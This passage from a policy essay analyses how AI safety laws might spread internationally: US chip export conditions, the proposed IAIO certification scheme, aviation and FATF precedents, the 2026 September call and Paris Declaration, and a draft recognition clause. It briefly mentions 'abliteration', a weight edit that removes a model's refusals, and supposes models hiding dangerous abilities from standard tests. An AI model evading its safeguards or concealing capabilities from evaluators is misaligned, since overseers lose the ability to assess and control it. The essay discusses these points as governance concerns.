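The clinics would probably rent a closed model that runs on the developer's servers and import no chips. The administration has separately restricted access to particular Anthropic and OpenAI models, but chip licences give it no direct control over what the clinics rent. A chip-based scheme would therefore work much better in the UAE and Malaysia than in Kenya.

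### Rival chips, smuggling and resentment

A government that dislikes the American conditions can try to buy chips from China instead. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. The episode suggests that Washington had considerable influence over Malaysia, but also that Huawei was a plausible alternative. Chinese manufacturers probably cannot yet equip many large foreign data centres while also meeting demand at home. If their output grows, governments will find it easier to refuse American conditions.

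Smuggling also makes it easier for buyers to refuse the rules. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore. A broker might secretly supply a company with a few thousand chips, but would have much more trouble supplying a national project that needs 50,000, a dedicated power station and regular help from Nvidia. Smuggling therefore weakens American influence over small buyers more than over governments with large public plans.

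A company can also rent chips in another country. The November rule largely prevents Chinese companies from doing this, but an Indonesian start-up can still rent from an operator in Japan. The licence requirement would therefore give Washington much influence over Indonesia only if the Indonesian government wanted data centres on its own soil.

Resentment was already visible in 2025, when the European Commission objected that the Diffusion Framework split the EU's single market by putting Germany in the trusted group and Poland in the middle one. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese government newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle". China has an obvious interest in this argument, but a country outside the group might agree with it, especially if Washington dropped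 conditions for a rich investor and kept them for everyone else.

### Why privacy law offered a steadier reward

The reward from an EU adequacy decision was usually smaller, but it was open to many more countries and to companies of every size. The largest gains from a chip agreement go to a few data-centre operators. In the UAE, the rule names two local companies and the rest must apply for licences individually, so most Emirati businesses have little reason to lobby for whatever law the United States might demand.

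Officials drafting privacy laws also knew roughly what to write, because they had a published standard and other countries' laws to work from. American officials decide on chip exports case by case, based on national security and foreign policy, so Indonesian officials could not tell from the UAE rule which law would earn their country the same treatment.

Even if the framework had required an AI law, the scheme's short life might have discouraged Indonesia from passing one. Four months after publishing the framework, the United States announced that it would not enforce it. Brazil took more than fifteen years from its first draft of a privacy law to an adequacy decision. A chip scheme would have to last through at least one change of American president before many parliaments could respond to it.

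If such a scheme lasted, it might persuade five to fifteen countries to adopt reporting rules, mostly countries with cheap electricity, large data-centre plans and a chip licence requirement they want to avoid. That range is a guess, since no government has yet offered such a scheme. Australia is planning reporting rules after the Medicare breach, without any reward.

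## Proposals to certify countries, and the declarations of 2026

A chip scheme run by the US government would last only as long as that government supported it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body instead. The body would certify countries whose AI laws met a common standard, and its members would restrict trade with uncertified countries. No government has adopted this plan. Two declarations in the autumn of 2026 contain some of the same ideas, but neither is binding or uses trade as a penalty.

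### Licences at home, restrictions at the border

Trager and colleagues call the body the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would write minimum standards with national regulators, then judge whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. German officials, for example, would supervise German developers, and the IAIO would assess the officials. Certifying countries instead of firms helps protect trade secrets. Inspectors at a frontier laboratory could learn how to train a frontier model, and the United States would be very unlikely to admit an inspection team with Chinese members.

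The standards could require each country to license three things:

1. Any frontier model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, for instance 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe the project to its regulator in advance, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the risks.
2. Any company that trains such models. It would have to show that it could protect them and had obeyed earlier rules.
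3. Any data centre with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Its operator would have to account for the chips, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

These example figures date from 2023 and would now cover too many models. SK Telecom's A.X K1 would need a licence even though it is far from the frontier.

Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and models to those countries. A member could still refuse these exports to a certified country for other reasons.

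In a stricter version, a country has to write the trade restrictions into its own law before the IAIO certifies it. Agreements often fail because no government wants to take on the burden of punishing a violator. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act to stop it. But Trager and colleagues accept that if one large market left, others might drop the restrictions too.

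### Aircraft, ships and bank transfers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. National governments put pressure on other countries to meet ICAO standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States, however good a particular airline is. Kenya passed the FAA's assessment in February 2017, and Kenya Airways began direct flights to New York the following year.

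The International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way. Foreign ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that neglects its duties. Other countries' ships may also face inspections and delays after calling at that country's ports, so even a country without a fleet has a reason to comply.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up, has 40 recommendations against money laundering and checks whether a country's laws work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks then tend to examine payments involving those countries more closely. It added Kenya to the grey list in February 2024, and Kenya tightened its money-laundering laws the next year. FATF listing is probably the best precedent for an importing country, because the extra checks slow payments, which hurts ordinary businesses as well as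 banks.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that, and ICAO did not start auditing all its members until 1999. They also report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The FATF figures are better evidence that outside pressure gets laws passed, though nobody knows how far money laundering has declined.

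### Certification seen from Nairobi

Kenya would have to adopt all three licences, even though it has no frontier developer to apply for the first two. Under the stricter version, it would also have to keep out AI from uncertified countries, which would probably be most of the work. Officials would need to know which models Kenyan hospitals, banks and phone companies used.

The IAIO could inspect companies on behalf of any government that asked, while the government kept the power to fine them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full Kenyan agency would need 15 specialists at $60,000 each and $600,000 for testing and secure premises, a total of $1.5 million a year. If the IAIO did the inspections, Kenya might only have to pay four officials the same salary and the IAIO a $100,000 fee, a total of $340,000 a year.

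An AI assistant that serves 1,000 clinics and processes 500 million tokens a day would cost $365,000 a year at $2 per million tokens. The full agency would cost four times as much, so it would make sense only if many other Kenyan institutions also depended on foreign models.

In return, Kenya would keep its access to members' models and chips and could get help with its regulation. Kenya can already buy most of these models and chips without passing a law, so the plan would first have to restrict access, without offering a fallback like Europe's contract clauses.

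The penalty for being refused a certificate depends on how members word the import rule. In one passage, Trager and colleagues propose admitting AI products only if every country in the supply chain has a certificate. Elsewhere they require only that the AI was trained in a certified country. A Nairobi call centre, for example, might use an American model to answer a German retailer's customers. If the United States had a certificate and Kenya did not, the first wording could end the contract, but the second would not affect it. A ban on exporting models to Kenya would be harsher than either, because the call centre would lose the model itself.

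### Tracing AI in a supply chain

The Forest Stewardship Council uses chain-of-custody audits to track certified wood from forest to shop. Such audits are useful when nobody can tell a certified product from an uncertified one by looking at it. Telling them apart is even harder with AI. If a programmer uses an uncertified model to write part of an accounting program, the finished code may show no trace of it. A developer can attach a digital mark to a file to show its origin, but that doesn't help if the programmer leaves the mark out.

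Asking every exporter of shirts, flowers or software to document its use of AI would be expensive, especially for small firms. A more practical rule would cover only AI models and the services that run directly on them. For example, a hospital's supplier can name the model in the contract, and an inspector can check it.

The narrower rule would also be easier to defend at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security. For a measure that relies on the health exception, WTO judges weigh four things:

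- the importance of the aim;
- how much the measure contributes to it;
- how far the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues think their controls would probably pass if they reduced risk effectively. A ban on untested models in hospitals might well pass. A ban on shirts designed with an uncertified model would restrict a lot of trade for little safety, and regulating the model is an obvious alternative.

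A government's rules on goods are also easier to defend under WTO law if they follow an international standard. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers counts a standards body as international only if all WTO members can join, so standards set by a closed club of rich countries would not qualify. For AI services, GATS Article VII might also require the club's members to give outsiders a chance to seek recognition.

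### Models that anyone can download

Trade restrictions work best when a seller can refuse a customer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, perhaps from a server in a certified country. A regulator could blocklist the original file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, but the blocklist would miss every customised version because changing a single parameter changes the hash.

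Data-centre licences would not fill the gap, because about fifty chips could serve 1,000 clinics, and that is far below the example limit of 1,000 chips.

Kenya could still control large, visible users. It could require hospitals and banks to record which models they run and forbid them from using models without an accepted test. It could also ask hosting platforms to remove a model that turned out to be dangerous. Hospitals would mostly obey because they could lose their licences, but criminal gangs would not. Anyone who had downloaded the model before a platform removed it would also still have a copy.

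Protection against deliberate misuse therefore has to come before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. The developer's home country is best placed to require tests at that stage. If China stayed out of the scheme, certification would not ensure that DeepSeek's downloadable models were tested before release.

### A certification club without the largest powers

The United States sees no need for global controls on AI, while China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If the United States were not certified, members would have to either refuse ChatGPT and Claude, along with any goods made with their help, or exempt the country that leads the field. They would surely choose the exemption, and the import ban would then apply mainly to countries with less to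 sell.

American developers are more open to outside oversight than the US government is. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that in July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role. Such a body could cover the most important models from the start. But an importing country would then depend on American goodwill, and two months after these proposals the White House was asking developers not to give new models to British testers.

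A club could instead admit individual companies, as the EU did with American companies under its privacy rules. OpenAI or Anthropic would accept inspection by a member government in exchange for recognition across the club. Both companies have already signed an international declaration on AI safety that the US government did not sign.

### The September call and the Paris Declaration

The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland started the first of the two texts, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it by its launch on 21 September. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France then hosted the talks that produced the second, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety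 and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which companies also signed.

| | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 21 countries and the European Commission; among them Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | None | Nine, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
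| Notable absentees | China, France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States | China, Germany, India, Kenya, the United States and the European Commission; Google and Meta |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Alert systems and a common classification of incidents |
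| International body | UN members explore one that could set standards and enable verification | Existing networks; signatories explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Legal force | A political appeal | A political pledge |

The signatures on the Paris text changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists a tenth company, Sakana AI, which is not in the Dutch version. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the talks, but the United States did not sign.

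The September call demands more, but mostly from parties other than its signatories. They call on companies to accept mandatory tests but don't promise to pass laws requiring them. The call also asks governments to give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation, which would help Kenya more than another set of principles would.

The Paris signatories committed to less, but they made the commitments themselves. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Any importing country could use these, whether or not it signed. Developers also committed to being able to shut down a model during training and internal use, when it is least clear whether the EU's AI Act applies.

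The declaration is weak on downloadable models. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that changes a model's weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests, but they do not promise to prevent it or to hold back any model.

The sentence closest to a recognition clause commits the signatories to ensure strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Because this wording includes recognised standards, a small country such as Sierra Leone could recognise the EU's Code of Practice instead of writing its own standard. Developers that signed the declaration would then have promised to follow the Code there.

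That promise is less firm than it sounds. The declaration does not oblige Sierra Leone to recognise any standard, and it does not specify how strict a standard must be. If Canada recognises a standard, Japan does not have to accept it. The declaration also does not specify which country's authority counts when an American company sells a model in Freetown. OpenAI could argue that American authorities count, even though the US government never signed.

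The Dutch government labels the text a "diplomatic statement". It has no penalties or deadlines, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked a means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reports. A developer that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but not a fine, unless national law already required what it had promised. Firmer rules may follow, since Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

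### A draft recognition clause

A recognition clause needs a reward that its members control and importing countries lack. Confidential safety information would suit this purpose. A government that passed a suitable law would receive detailed test reports and warnings about incidents elsewhere, while one that failed could still buy models. The clause could have six parts:

1. Scope: Members accept one another's supervision of frontier developers for tests of dangerous abilities and for the security of model weights. Each keeps its own rules on local languages, medicine and privacy. A developer from a country outside the arrangement may join alone if it accepts inspection by a member.
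2. Test: To receive confidential reports, a country must have a law that makes developers report break-ins and injuries on its territory within 72 hours. It must also name an office to receive the reports and punish leaks. To have its supervision accepted by others, it must show that it can inspect a developer and order changes.
3. Assessor: A panel of seven specialists decides and publishes its reasons. At least three come from importing countries, and none from the applicant. They read the law and examine how the office handled two real or simulated incidents.
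4. Review: Recognition expires after three years unless the panel renews it. The panel updates the test every year.
5. Suspension: A country has six months to correct a failure, but the panel can stop confidential reports immediately after a leak. Developers must still warn the country about break-ins on its own territory. If a developer's supervision loses recognition, hospitals have a year to replace its models. Any member may stop relying on another's supervision for a year if it publishes evidence of a danger that the tests missed.
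6. Support: Richer members pay for shared inspectors, a model law and training. A low-income country can hold provisional recognition for four years while it sets up its office.

The test's two levels follow the Common Criteria, under which Ethiopia can accept certificates without issuing any. Kenya could reach the lower level with a short law and a small office. The expiry date and the year allowed for replacing a model address the late reviews and sudden annulments of European adequacy decisions.

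The panel would have fewer ties to the largest developers than the board that Trager and colleagues suggest. They consider reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Reserved seats may be necessary to get powerful states to join a global organisation, but they would let those states judge their own supervision. Those states could instead have a larger say in writing the technical standards, without deciding who meets them.

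Aviation offers a precedent for such support. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site until the country had resolved a significant safety concern.

### Weak rules and excluded countries

The clause could easily make AI less safe. Governments would be tempted to set the test at a level they already met and to resist changes that would make them fail. If Britain discovered that models can hide dangerous abilities from the standard tests, it would want stricter ones, but it would already have agreed to accept supervision by members that still used the old tests. Developers could also move to the most lenient member, and hospitals might trust an international label more than it deserved.

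The escape clause in the fifth part is the main answer. It would let Britain run its own tests for a year without waiting for the panel, and publishing the evidence would put pressure on the other members. The yearly update and the expiry date would also help. None of this would work if members treated renewal as a diplomatic courtesy, so the panel would occasionally have to refuse an important country.

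Poor countries, by contrast, complain that rich countries would probably write most of the test, and that a government with no AI specialists could fail it no matter how much it cared about safety. The EU's record gives them reason to worry, since no African country had an adequacy decision by early December 2026, although Kenya was close.

Under this clause, a refused country would stop receiving confidential reports but keep its models and the warnings about its own territory. A government with little to lose has less reason to pass a law. Harsher penalties would probably produce more laws, as the FATF's lists seem to have done, but they could also take a working diagnostic tool away from patients because their government had missed a deadline. It is better for AI laws to spread somewhat more slowly than to risk that.

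The reply to poor countries also depends on richer members paying. At a hypothetical $340,000 per country per year, supporting 20 countries would cost $6.8 million a year. Without that money, provisional recognition would expire after four years, and the countries with the fewest specialists would be the first to lose it.
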